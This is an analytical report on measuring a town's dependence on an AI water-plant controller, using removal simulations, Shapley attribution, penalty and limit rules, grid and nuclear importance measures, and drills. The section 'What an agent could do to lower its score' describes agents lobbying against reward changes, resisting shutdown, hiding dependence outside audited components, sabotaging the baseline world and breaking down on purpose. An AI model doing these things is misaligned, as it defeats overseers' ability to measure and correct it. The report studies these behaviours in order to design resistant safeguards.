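Frequent checks also limit forecasting errors. According to *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026), a model that receives new observations at every step keeps its error near a fixed minimum, while a model that runs without them accumulates error. Timing matters when the number of checks is limited. Wang's *Certified World Models* describes a simulated chaotic system with a fixed number of observations. When the observations were scheduled using a model that estimated error growth accurately, the forecasts exceeded the error limit 10% of the time. With a model that overestimated error growth about threefold, the observations ran out too early, and the forecasts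 exceeded the limit 63% of the time.

### Where the induction breaks

A badly designed check can miss slow erosion every time. In the earlier example of a straight-line decline, the level the town's service would fall to after a removal drops by 2.5 units a quarter. If inspectors can measure that level only to within 5 units, a comparison with the previous quarter will never show a clear decline. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that robots' repeated minor failures can add up to wear, delay and extra work for people.

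Inspectors should instead compare each reading with the fixed safety floor and leave a margin for measurement error and the next quarter's decline. With a floor of 40 units, a measurement error of up to 5 and a quarterly decline of up to 2.5, the reading has to be at least 47.5. If the readings are accurate, the controller passes for the last time at week 117 and fails at week 130, when service after a removal would still start at 45 units. If every reading is 5 units too high, the controller first fails at week 156, just as the true level reaches the floor. The margin works only if the town can lose no more than 2.5 units in a quarter.

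Capacity that nobody measures is a harder problem. The inspectors may count operators and test valves but overlook the one person who knows how the plant behaves after heavy rain. They may not know about the hospital's dialysis schedule. Thirty towns could also each pass by naming the same relief crew, which could not help them all at once. The induction then proves only that the measured capacity remains, which may not be enough to run the plant.

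Outside shocks can remove capacity between checks. An epidemic might keep most of the operators from working for months, or the only maker of the old pumps might close. If the shock was not among the listed disturbances, the town may find that the situation is no longer removable and that step 3 offers no safe way out. Checking more often would reveal the loss sooner but would not restore the capacity.

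The checks can also be wrong. If each has a 1% chance of passing a town that should fail, and the errors are independent, there is about an 82% chance that twenty checks include no such error. The inspectors can catch an earlier error by measuring again, but not if they repeat it, for example by using the same incomplete list every time.

A few long-range probes are therefore worth running, even if their numbers are rough. A probe for week 260, run before installation, would suggest that the controller is likely to fail the recurring check within a few years unless the town keeps training operators. The council could then include the operators' wages in the price of the controller before it signs the contract.

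## Charging the loss to an action and deciding with it

The removal branches show how much the town would lose without its controller. Before acting on that figure, the council has to decide which action to assign the loss to and what to do when the loss is high. The rules below were constructed for this report, and their figures for the town are invented.

### Two systems that back each other up

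Suppose the town has two controllers, A and B, and either can run the plant alone. If one fails, the other takes over within seconds and the town loses nothing. If both fail, the net dependence loss is 1,000 units, because nobody can run the plant by hand. An analyst who removes one controller at a time finds no loss and so charges nothing to either, even though the town needs at least one of them.

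Lawyers meet the same problem when two campers each let a fire escape, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and under that test neither camper caused the loss. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, argue that an act can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it. They measure that contribution with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a gain or cost that several parties produce together.

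To apply the rule to removals, the analyst takes the systems away one after another, charges each with the extra loss at its turn, and averages over every possible order. With A and B there are two orders. The controller that goes first adds 0 and the other adds 1,000, so each controller's average is 500. For n systems, the charge to system i is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [L(S with i) − L(S)]

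where L(S) is the net dependence loss from removing the set of systems S, |S| is the number of systems in it, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The charges always add up to the loss from removing everything.

Charging each system with the loss from removing it alone can also overstate the total loss. If controller A cannot work without sensor network C, removing either one or both causes the same loss of 1,000. The separate charges add up to 2,000, while the Shapley value again assigns 500 to each.

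Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a simple way to detect such cases. They are interested in incidents involving many AI agents, where a harmful act can be spread over interchangeable agents until removing any single one would have made no difference. They call this "attribution laundering". Their measure compares the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. With removal losses in place of their probabilities of harm, it becomes

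ρ = [L(all) − Σ L(i)] / L(all)

| Arrangement | Loss without one | Loss without both | Charged one at a time | Shapley charge | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B back each other up | 0 | 1,000 | 0 in total | 500 each | 1 |
| A and B do separate jobs | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 in total | 500 each | 0 |
| A cannot work without C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 in total | 500 each | −1 |

Shares can be unequal. Ferey and Dehez describe three firms that pour a chemical into a salmon pond, where 75 units are enough to kill the fish. One firm pours 50 units and the others pour 30 each. The but-for test puts the whole loss on the firm that poured 50, although those 50 units alone would not have killed the fish. The Shapley value charges that firm two-thirds of the loss and each of the others one-sixth.

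Ten components form 1,023 sets, so an exact calculation needs 1,023 removal branches for each date and sample instead of ten. Averaging over a few dozen random orders gives a good estimate with much less computation. The analyst also has to estimate how likely each joint removal is. If A and B come from different suppliers and run on separate power, the chance of losing both in a given year might be 0.001, which makes the expected charge 1 unit a year, or half a unit each. If both run on the same cloud service, the chance might be 0.04, which raises the expected charge to 20 units a year each. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protections that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions.

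### Actions years apart and developers who never meet

The Shapley value gives every order of installation equal weight, but real installations happen in one order. Suppose the town installs A, its operators leave, and three years later it buys B as a backup. The town already depended on A by then, and charging 500 units to B's installation would discourage it from buying a backup that makes it safer. If the analyst had already charged the full 1,000 to A, the charges would total 1,500 for a loss of 1,000.

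For a decision about a new action, it is better to charge the increase that the action causes:

charge to action k = L after action k − L before action k

L is the forecast loss from removing everything the town relies on. These charges add up to the total growth in dependence, so no loss is counted twice. The charge is 1,000 for A and 0 for B. In a different history, the town keeps its operators as a backup for A, then buys B and dismisses the operators because two controllers seem safe enough. The charge is then 0 for A and 1,000 for B. This may look unfair to B's developer, but it shows the council the whole loss while it can still keep the operators.

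An agent could easily evade a limit on each charge by splitting one large installation into fifty small ones, so any limit should apply to the running total.

Dividing the damages after a failure is a different task. Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) uses a weighted Shapley value for harms with successive causes, combining how much each party caused with how responsible it was. A court could use this to make the developer of A pay something in the second history, even though the council was right to charge the whole increase to B when it decided.

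When the systems come from different developers, one-at-a-time charges can also make both developers careless. In *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, Lando and Schweizer (2021) give the example of two firms that can pollute a river. One polluter alone kills fish worth 70, both together kill fish worth 100, and each firm can avoid polluting at a cost of 49. If both pollute, stopping one would save fish worth only 30, so each firm pays 30 under the but-for test. Neither has a reason to spend 49 while the other pollutes. The Shapley charge is the average of 70 and 30, or 50, which is just enough to make each firm stop. Lando and Schweizer prove that Shapley charges give the right incentives when the parties act at the same time, but note that they may not when one party acts after another.

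With many developers, each one's separate charge can be close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten fishermen overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and so bears almost no individual blame. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses the term "responsibility gap" for outcomes that break a rule although no agent is individually responsible. Friedenberg and Halpern assign blame to the group and use the Shapley value to divide it among the members. They reduce the group's blame if its members would have found it very hard to coordinate, so fishermen with no common language would bear very little.

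That reduction makes sense for assigning blame but not for forecasting the loss, because the town loses the same 1,000 units whether or not the developers of A and B have ever spoken. The council may be the only party that knows about both systems, so it should simulate the joint removal itself instead of relying on each supplier's analysis of its own product.

After a failure, the council would also need evidence of who did what. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions from logs, and that some outcomes have no single point of failure. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe an audit system for fleets of robots, where the machine vendor, software provider, factory operator, insurer and regulator all have reason to blame one another. The system keeps a tamper-evident record of every command between machines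 and gives each party a graded share of responsibility. In their tests, the error in those shares was a third of the standard method's.

### Penalty, limit or review

Once the council knows the loss charged to an action, it can subtract a multiple of that loss from the agent's reward. It can also forbid the action, or have a person review it, if the loss is too large. These methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same plan.

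Suppose the agent could install the controller with a rule that operators run the plant by hand one week in five. Of the controller's 5,200 units of benefit over 260 weeks, the town gives up at most a fifth, or 1,040 units. Assume that with regular practice, service after a removal at week 52 or week 260 falls only to 90 and recovers in four weeks, for a loss of 20 units. With the removal probabilities used earlier, the expected charge is then

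0.01 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.14 × 20 ≈ 4

instead of 300, so the practice saves about 296 units. An agent that maximises benefit minus expected loss would refuse to spend 1,040 units to save 296. The table shows what happens under other rules, assuming for simplicity that the town collects five full years of benefit.

| Decision rule | Without practice | With practice | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
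| Benefit minus expected loss | 4,900 | 4,156 | Without |
| Benefit minus average of the worst 20% | 3,700 | 4,141 | With |
| Benefit minus worst case | 3,200 | 4,140 | With |
| Service never below 40 after a removal | Fails at week 260 | Passes | With |

The assumption about practice may be generous. At the 37.5% break-even share from *The enrichment paradox*, practice would reduce the town's benefit by up to 1,950 units, leaving at least 3,250.

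**A weighted penalty** suits losses that the town can trade against other things. Its weakness is that the weight needed to protect the town's water depends on the chance of removal, even when the town's need for water stays the same. With an expected-loss penalty, the agent would adopt the practice only if each unit of loss counted about 3.5 times. If the chance of removal in the last four years were 0.05 instead of 0.14, the weight would have to be about 8.8.

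Lindner and colleagues point out that a weight can stand in for a limit. In optimisation, the weight corresponds to a *Lagrange multiplier*, the penalty per unit at which an agent would choose to respect the limit even if it weren't imposed. Finding that weight by trial and error is risky. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but a fixed step can jump from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does harm. In the town's case, any weight between about 3.5 and 1,080 leads the agent to install the controller with the practice. If practice reduced the losses only to 300 units, the range would be about 4 to 73, and a designer who lowered the weight from 1,000 in steps of 100 would miss it.

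**A hard limit** suits losses that no saving can justify. The agent has to keep service above 40 units at every probe date, so it must include the practice, find an equally effective measure, or leave the controller out. It still has a reason to look for the cheapest measure. If a simulation showed that practising one week in ten was enough, the cost would fall to 520 units.

A limit puts forecasts of 39 and 41 units on opposite sides, although no world model of a town is that precise. The council could instead require that the chance of a breach stay below 1%, but showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 samples without a breach. A limit can also be impossible to meet. A town that already depends on an ageing automatic system fails the test before the agent does anything, and a strict limit would stop the agent from replacing that system. In that case, the council need only require that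 the agent's action make a breach no more likely and no deeper.

**A trigger for human review** suits cases where the score is uncertain or the council disagrees about values. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, especially when it conflicts with the reward for the task. The waterworks presents such a conflict, and the people who drink the water should decide whether to give up a fifth of the benefit for a safer year five. Similarly, in HANSARD, the system can hold an action when an indicator crosses its threshold, until a person approves it. Sardianos and colleagues set the thresholds before the system starts work, partly because agents under pressure to satisfy a monitor can learn behaviour that makes the monitor less informative.

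Human reviewers may approve too much. Conitzer makes this point about shutdown decisions, which depend on people judging the AI correctly and then giving up its benefits. A council that saves 20 units a week is similarly tempted to keep the saving. The reviewer should see the lowest forecast level of service as well as the average loss, and should have the authority to refuse.

The three uses work best together. The council could apply the limit to safe drinking water and use a penalty with a weight of about one to rank the plans that meet it. It could then send a plan to review if service comes within 10 units of the floor, if ρ is close to 1, or if the model has no reliable estimate.

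### What an agent could do to lower its score

Any score that affects an agent's reward gives it a reason to change the score without changing the danger.

The most serious case is an agent that lowers its expected charge by making the system harder to switch off. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) shows a similar motive in a toy world. An agent runs a car factory and gets twice as much reward for a petrol car as for an electric one, until people change its reward to penalise petrol cars. At each step, it can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the change. An ordinary agent lobbies whenever it has enough influence to increase its total reward by doing so, and if its influence is great enough, it prevents the change altogether.

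Holtman's remedy is to add a term to the reward that exactly offsets what the agent would gain or lose from the change. The agent then plans as though the change will never come, and in this toy world it never lobbied. But it still lobbied at some intermediate levels of influence in another toy world, where people would eventually sabotage a factory that ignored their instructions.

Withdrawal analysis can more simply keep the score from giving the agent a motive to resist removal, by imposing the removal dates instead of predicting them. The controller is removed in the week 260 branch even if the agent has locked the control room and persuaded every councillor to keep the controller, so neither step changes the charge. The agent may still have other reasons to resist being switched off.

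Imposed dates give no credit for real improvements in reliability, even though a developer who halves the rate of breakdowns deserves a lower expected charge. The council can allow for this by keeping separate weights for breakdowns and deliberate removal. It can update the breakdown weights using independent tests and keep the removal weights fixed whatever the agent does.

An agent could also move dependence into components that are not on the analyst's list. It might put the pump schedule inside the billing system, so that the plant keeps running when the simulation removes the controller. Or it might encourage the hospital to plan its dialysis around the pressure forecasts, which creates dependence outside the waterworks. Somebody other than the agent should write the list, based on what people use rather than what the agent says it installed. The analyst should also run one branch that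 removes everything the agent has written, configured, bought or delegated. If this causes a loss of 2,000 units, and removing all the listed components together causes a loss of 300, the other 1,700 come from something missing from the list.

That branch needs a trustworthy record of the agent's work. In HANSARD, separate recorders that the agents cannot control log every model call, tool call, message, memory change and task delegation. Entries are numbered, so a missing one leaves a visible gap. The system can also flag, before any harm occurs, a pending action that no single agent is essential to.

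Because the net loss is N − R, an agent can reduce it by making the never-built world worse. For example, it might advise the town to retire its operators a year before installing the controller, so that the simulation of the never-built world starts without them. Starting that simulation before the agent's first involvement with the town, including any advice, prevents this.

An agent can most easily avoid a charge by doing nothing useful. If it has no way to preserve fallback capacity, the controller brings 5,200 units of benefit and an expected loss of 300, so the agent scores better by building nothing whenever the weight on the loss is above about 17. Dividing losses among agents can also discourage useful work. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration (2024)* reports the criticism that the Shapley value can assign more blame to agents who contribute more to a task.

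In a subtler version, a controller breaks down on purpose so that operators stay in practice. It would score well in a removal branch while giving the town worse water. The council can discourage both kinds of behaviour by keeping the weight moderate, holding the working system to a minimum standard of service, and scoring the option of doing nothing as well. If the old plant has its own failures, refusing to replace it also does harm. The agent should still be free to offset the loss in desirable ways, such as proposing practice weeks or spare parts, and receive the lower charge that results.

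### Dependence worth having

People are right to rely on vaccines and power grids, so a method that advised against them would be a bad one. Yet both could score badly in a removal branch. After decades of vaccination, few people have immunity from a past infection, so if the vaccine disappeared, an outbreak could be worse than in a population that had never used it. A city that lost its electricity would also be worse off than one that had never had any, because nobody has kept the hand pumps, coal stores and oil lamps.

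The objection completely refutes a penalty based on the gross loss, which grows with the value of whatever people would lose. It also refutes the view that a large net dependence loss is enough reason to reject an action. That loss leaves out the benefits, which for the town are about twelve times the expected loss in each further year. If no safer design existed, everyone who might go without water had shared in the savings, and service stayed above the floor, the town would be right to depend on it.

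The objection is weaker when people could have most of the benefit with less dependence. Hospitals, for example, use the power grid but keep generators. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for changing over, which all reduce the harm of an interruption while letting people keep the service. Such measures are worth considering where the charge is high.

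A hard limit needs more care here, since losing the whole grid for a year would push almost any city below a reasonable floor. The limit makes more sense if it covers only removals that a single plausible cause could bring about. One cause is unlikely to stop every power station in a well-designed grid for long, or every maker of a vaccine that several companies produce. Relying on one station for a city's power, or on one factory for a vaccine, would violate the limit. People would then have a reason to add suppliers instead of giving up electricity. If no available design passes, and refusing the system would itself lead to deaths, human reviewers should decide.

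### When the planner has already counted the failure

A planner with a long horizon and correct values seems not to need this analysis. It would already consider the chance that the controller fails in year five and the harm to a town without operators, so adding a charge for the same failure would count it twice.

The mistake can change a decision. Suppose a stock of spare parts costs 400 units and cuts the expected loss by 296. The town should not buy the parts, because it would lose 104 units on average. A perfect planner with an additional penalty of weight one would count the saving twice, as 592 units, and buy them.

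The objection succeeds if the planner looks far enough ahead to include the recovery, tracks fallback capacity, assigns the right probability to every kind of removal, and weighs dry taps as heavily as people do. In that case, the right weight for the penalty is zero. A limit would also be unnecessary, because correct values would already include any level of service that people refuse to trade away.

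The engineers in the first example met none of these conditions because they stopped their simulation at day thirty. Between these extremes, the analyst should charge only for what the planner leaves out. If the planner correctly accounts for first-year removals and their aftermath, it already includes 20 of the 300 units, and the charge should cover the remaining 280. If the horizon is long but the model assumes that trained operators never leave, it is better to fix the model than to add a penalty.

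The objection also fails if designers have deliberately made the agent ignore its own removal, as in Holtman's car factory. In one version, the equipment for building electric cars breaks for good at step ten unless the agent stops for maintenance at step three. An ordinary agent foresees the change in its reward, so it does the maintenance without any special penalty, but it also lobbies against the change. An agent that plans as though its reward will never change does not lobby, but it lets the equipment break because it expects to build petrol cars forever. Holtman restored the maintenance by adding a large penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars. For such an agent, a charge for lost fallback capacity counts the harm only once, because nothing else in its plan counts it.

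## Checking the simulated losses against drills, outages and established removal tests

If the council pays for practice weeks because of a simulated loss of 2,000 units, someone will eventually ask how it knows the figure is right. Engineers and economists have estimated the effects of removing things for decades, and a few of those things have later failed. The council can borrow some of their arithmetic and learn from the failures which assumptions tend to be wrong.

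### Losing one part of a power grid

Grid operators continually test whether the grid could withstand losing a component. The *N−1 rule*, which *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) calls a cornerstone of reliability assessment, requires a grid to stay stable and within its limits after the loss of any single critical component. Suppose three power lines supply a city that uses 180 megawatts, and each can carry 100. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 each, so the grid passes. If demand rises to 210, they would have to carry 105 each, so the grid fails the test even while all three lines are working. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid can enter an official "alert state" if a single failure on the operator's list would breach a limit.

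*Data-Optimized Contingency Screening* (2026) describes three stages of the work: defining the possible failures, selecting the ones worth studying and evaluating those in detail. Selection matters because failures can combine in so many ways. A grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Operators often rank combinations with a quick approximation and study only the highest-ranked ones.

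Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, object that nothing guarantees the worst combinations will make the list. The list also goes out of date, because an outage that is harmless under light demand may be critical under heavy demand. They train a model to generate dangerous combinations for the grid's current condition, and define a measure of how many it catches:

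coverage = severe combinations on the shortlist / all severe combinations

On standard test networks with 14 to 118 connection points, their method found more severe combinations than random choice did with the same number of detailed simulations. Random choice is a weak baseline, but a withdrawal analyst can use the coverage formula with any screening method. With ten components, the analyst could fully simulate all 45 pairs once. If six pairs push service below the safety floor and the quick screen flagged only four of them, its coverage is 67%, which is too low for a water supply.

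N−1 analysis assumes today's control room staff, repair crews and backup power stations. That is reasonable for a forecast of the next few minutes, and operators repeat the test as conditions change. But it tests only whether the grid survives the loss of one component, so a grid can still pass after the people who know how to restart it from a collapse have retired. A removal branch has to allow for those departures before the probe date and then simulate what happens after the collapse.

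The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved both a loss larger than N−1 and a difficult restart. As voltage rose, generators disconnected to prevent damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so the disconnections pushed it higher. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation was lost in about 78 seconds, and over 50 million people lost power. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish grid, concluded that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The operator has an interest in that conclusion, but ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators, also found several interacting causes.

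The emergency plans worked as designed but still failed, because their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and the problem was excess voltage. Equipment that could have lowered the voltage was available, but about 42% of its capacity was disconnected at 12:32, and staff had no time to switch it on by hand. Afterwards, crews tried to restart six areas from local power stations, failed, and had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Some regions of Spain waited as long as 16 hours for power.

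A withdrawal analyst should therefore give a backup credit only for the kinds of failure its designers had in mind.

### Risk with a component failed

Nuclear engineers go further than a pass or fail. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined *risk achievement worth*, or RAW, which engineers usually calculate as a ratio:

RAW = risk with the component failed / normal risk

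Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, work through a small example. A system has two identical lines, and each line needs a working pump and a working valve. Over 24 hours, a pump has a 6.9% chance of failing and a valve 4.7%, so the chance that a line fails is

1 − 0.931 × 0.953 ≈ 0.113

The system fails only if both lines fail, and the probability of that is 0.113², or about 0.0128. If one pump has already failed, the system depends on the other line, so the risk rises to 0.113. The pump's risk achievement worth (RAW) is 0.113 / 0.0128, or about 8.8. A valve has the same RAW even though valves fail less often, because the calculation assumes the part has already failed, just as a removal branch assumes the removal has happened.

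Borgonovo and Smith also estimated the ratio without imposing any failures. They ran 50,000 ordinary simulations, picked out those in which a given component had failed, and counted how often the whole system failed among them. This gave values between 8.6 and 9.2 with a fraction of the computation. The shortcut works because their components fail independently. If a common cause such as a storm made components fail together, the estimate would have the bias described earlier, which comes from selecting failures instead of imposing them. Borgonovo and Smith leave such failures to later work.

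In a 2005 guideline, the US nuclear industry body NEI treats a component as a candidate for special attention if its RAW exceeds 2. For a common fault that disables several components at once, the threshold is 20. The pump's RAW is well above 2. If one fault stopped both pumps, the system would certainly fail, and the RAW would be 1 / 0.0128, or about 78.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US nuclear regulator, described the limits of such measures in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). Components that each matter little may matter a great deal as a group. An incomplete account of human performance distorts the results. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and nobody knows how they relate to the plant's overall risk. The committee wanted the experts who make the final decision to see how the results change under other assumptions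 and methods.

The ratio has a worse defect for withdrawal analysis. Suppose the town's controller has a 1% chance of failing each year. In year one, the operators would fail to take over 5% of the time. By year five, with hardly any operators left, they would fail 90% of the time.

| | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| Normal risk of unsafe water | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| Risk with the controller failed | 0.05 | 0.90 |
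| RAW as a ratio | 100 | 100 |
| RAW as a difference | 0.0495 | 0.891 |

The ratio is 100 in both years because the chance of a failed takeover multiplies both risks and cancels out. A council that watched only the ratio would miss the 18-fold increase in the danger from a controller failure. Vesely and colleagues also defined the measure as a difference, which reflects this increase as long as someone updates the takeover probability. Standard practice fixes the failure probabilities of everything except the component under test, so an analyst who borrows the method has to recalculate them at every probe date.

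### Extracting an industry

Economists remove whole industries in an exercise called *hypothetical extraction*. They start from an input–output table, which records what each industry buys from the others. Let x be the list of industries' outputs, f the amounts that households and other final buyers take, and A the inputs that each industry needs per unit of output. Then

x = Ax + f, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

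where I is the identity matrix. To extract an industry, the economist sets its row and column in A to zero, along with its entry in f, and solves again. The fall in total output is a measure of the industry's importance.

An invented region has a power company and some factories. A unit of goods requires 0.2 units of electricity, and a unit of electricity requires 0.1 units of goods. Final buyers want 60 units of electricity and 190 of goods. To meet all demand, the power company produces 100 units and the factories produce 200, or 300 in total. With the power company extracted, the factories produce 190 units. The loss is 110, of which 100 is the company's own output and 10 is the goods it used to buy from the factories.

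The factories' losses seem oddly small given that they have no electricity. The usual explanation is that they import whatever the extracted industry supplied. If they could not, they would produce nothing and the loss would be 300. The table doesn't show which figure is closer to the real loss, because that depends on spare cables to the next region, old generators and people who can run them, all of which disappear after years of reliable supply. The standard method does not represent time, and it also holds prices, final demand and the mix of inputs for each product fixed.

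Economists mainly use extraction to rank industries, and they can rarely check the results against a real case because industries seldom disappear suddenly. Input–output tables are still useful for finding dependencies that a component list omits. If hospitals buy heavily from the sector that the AI system has entered, the analyst should ask them what they would do without the system.

### What the law requires

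The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. A rented AI service would generally count as an outside computing service. The firm must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house.

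A withdrawal analyst can use details from an exit plan, such as the expected length of the move and the name of the replacement. But a firm can have a sound plan for an orderly transfer and still have no way to survive a sudden failure. The replacement may also run on the same AI model as the original. The Act does not require a firm to compare what it would lose next month with what it would lose in five years.

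Laws about AI itself have less to offer. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty governance instruments, including laws, standards and company policies, and found binding requirements to stop AI in only seven. Only three of those reach a system that is already running. On fallbacks, the EU AI Act says that high-risk systems may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup plans. Two American bills went a little further:

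- California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, lists moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security should consider requiring. Congress has not passed it.

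Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to keep essential services going when an AI system stops. Rules for each sector would define the minimum service required, such as enough capacity to triage patients or maintain water supplies. This minimum is close to the safety floor in withdrawal analysis. Perez finds no such duty in existing continuity law, but cites American rules to support this, and European finance rules come closer to imposing one.

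Perez also recounts a real removal with almost no notice. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been public for only three days, and few customers can have come to depend on it by then. Global access returned on 1 July. If hospitals had been using the model for five years, they would have had just as little time to prepare for such an order.

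A legal duty can also produce a plan that nobody could carry out. *AI Debris* warns of "paper compliance", and its proposed checklist for retiring AI systems requires evidence that an auditor can inspect. The most convincing evidence of fallback capacity would be the result of switching the system off.

### Predict, switch off, compare, correct

Software companies deliberately disable parts of their own systems, a practice called *fault injection* or *chaos engineering*. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are around to respond. Netflix also rehearses losing an entire region of Amazon's cloud. In September 2015, a fault in an Amazon database service brought down more than twenty other services in one region. Netflix reported only a brief interruption and credited the rehearsals. This is the company's own account, and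 there is no record of how it would have fared without them. Its recovery also consisted largely of redirecting traffic to machines that were already running, which is much quicker than retraining operators.

A cyberattack in December 2015 was a harder test of manual fallbacks. Attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand. The switches still had manual controls, and the crews knew how to use them. In the simulator tests mentioned earlier, which were closer to a drill, more than a third of the airline pilots failed basic tasks.

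For the waterworks, an analyst could combine prediction and drill as follows.

1. Choose a small removal that staff can reverse, such as one of the plant's four treatment lines for eight hours. Decide in advance when to abandon the test.
2. Run the world model for exactly that test, with the same crew, stocks and amount of warning. Record the prediction and its range before anyone touches a switch.
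3. Switch the controller off, and confirm that it is off. Perez lists six places where people can interrupt an AI agent, and stopping the model alone may leave its earlier instructions running. If the controller has already queued a day of pump commands, the first hours of the drill test nothing.
4. Time each stage separately, from noticing the failure to taking control to reaching steady output.
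5. Correct the part of the model that was wrong, and check the corrected model on drills that played no part in the correction.
6. Repeat with a larger or longer removal once the predictions hold up.

Step 4 matters because total output doesn't show which part of a prediction was wrong. Suppose the model predicts that operators will take over after one hour and then run the line at 80% of normal output, which averages 70% over an eight-hour shift. The drill produces only 59%. The operators may have needed three hours to take over and then reached 95%, or they may have taken over after one hour but managed only 68%. In a failure lasting a month, output would average about 95% of normal in the first case and about 68% in the second.

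A single drill provides little evidence about whether the model's stated uncertainty is right. If the analyst gives ranges that should contain the result 90% of the time, about one drill in ten should fall outside them. If the ranges were right, four or more misses in ten independent drills would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so an analyst who sees that many should widen the ranges or look for a cause missing from the model.

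### Why drills look better than failures

Most drills are short, and a town can get through them on stored supplies. If the reservoir holds twelve hours of water, the taps keep running through an eight-hour drill however badly the operators perform. In the second week of a real failure, the crew is tired, the treatment chemicals are running low, and a pump has broken and nobody has been able to order parts for it.

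Announcing a drill improves the result further, because managers put their best people on the shift and check the valves beforehand. Everyone also knows the controller will be back by evening, so they can postpone maintenance and difficult decisions. In a partial drill, all the experienced staff can gather around one line, whereas they would have to split up if all four lines failed.

A responsible council will end a drill before anyone's water becomes unsafe, so a drill cannot show the worst outcome. The analyst should therefore record the loss in an abandoned drill as "at least this bad". Dropping the drill from the data, or treating the service level when the controller came back as the final result, would make the fallback look stronger than it is.

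Drills can also overstate the loss from a long outage. People may spend most of the first hour looking for the handbook, so multiplying that hour's loss by the length of the outage would give too high a total. The studies of AI withdrawal described earlier have the same problem, since many measured people shortly after an interruption.

It helps to change one thing at a time between drills. The town could run an announced drill, then an unannounced one of the same length, then a longer one. If surprise doubles the time people need to take over, the analyst can apply that ratio to sudden removals in the model. The analyst still needs records of real outages to extrapolate from a day to months.

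Drills also change what they measure, because they give operators practice, as the AI's periodic failures did in the simulations in *The enrichment paradox*. Results from quarterly drills show how operators cope when they practise every quarter. If a later council cuts the drills to save money, the good results will no longer apply, perhaps without anyone noticing. The analyst should include the drills and their cost in the kept world, and run another branch in which the drills end.

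Google's engineers have used this effect deliberately. An internal service called Chubby, which helps programs coordinate with one another, was so reliable that other teams built software on the assumption that it would never fail. The engineers set a reliability target and took the global service down themselves in any quarter when real failures had not used up the permitted downtime. Teams that depended on it too heavily found out early, while the dependence was still easy to remove.

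Measuring unpractised staff requires a different design. If thirty towns installed the same controller in the same year, researchers could pick five at random each year for their first drill. After six years they would have first-time results for one to six years of use, a comparison the withdrawal studies lack. Five towns a year would give only a rough curve. Keeping a town from practising just to collect data would also be wrong, so this design suits towns that had no plans to drill anyway.

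### Signs of a bad estimate

A loss that stays the same at every probe date is the first thing to question, because the model may leave out a decline in fallback capacity. The analyst can test this by deleting half of the operators from the saved state at week 260. If the loss still doesn't change, the branch is not using the staffing figures.

Simulated recovery should be no faster than recovery from any comparable outage on record, unless the analyst can explain the difference. In the 2025 blackout, some regions of Spain waited 16 hours for power, even though the country had professional grid crews, written restoration plans and live connections to France and Morocco. Voice communication failures and local power stations that were hard to start slowed the work. A model that restores a regional grid in two hours has probably left out problems like these. The expert panel on the blackout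 later called for realistic restart tests every three years and for voice links that work for at least 24 hours without the public network.

Data on how people lose a skill are a poor basis for choosing a curve to predict how they regain it. *The enrichment paradox* fits four curves to seven average maths scores from wealthy countries. Three of the curves imply that people eventually recover after the technology goes away, while the paper presents the fourth, its own model, as implying almost no recovery once ability has fallen far enough. The paper's model fits best, but its score on the usual statistical measure is only 1.7 better than that of the next-best model, and statisticians generally treat a gap below 2 as weak evidence.

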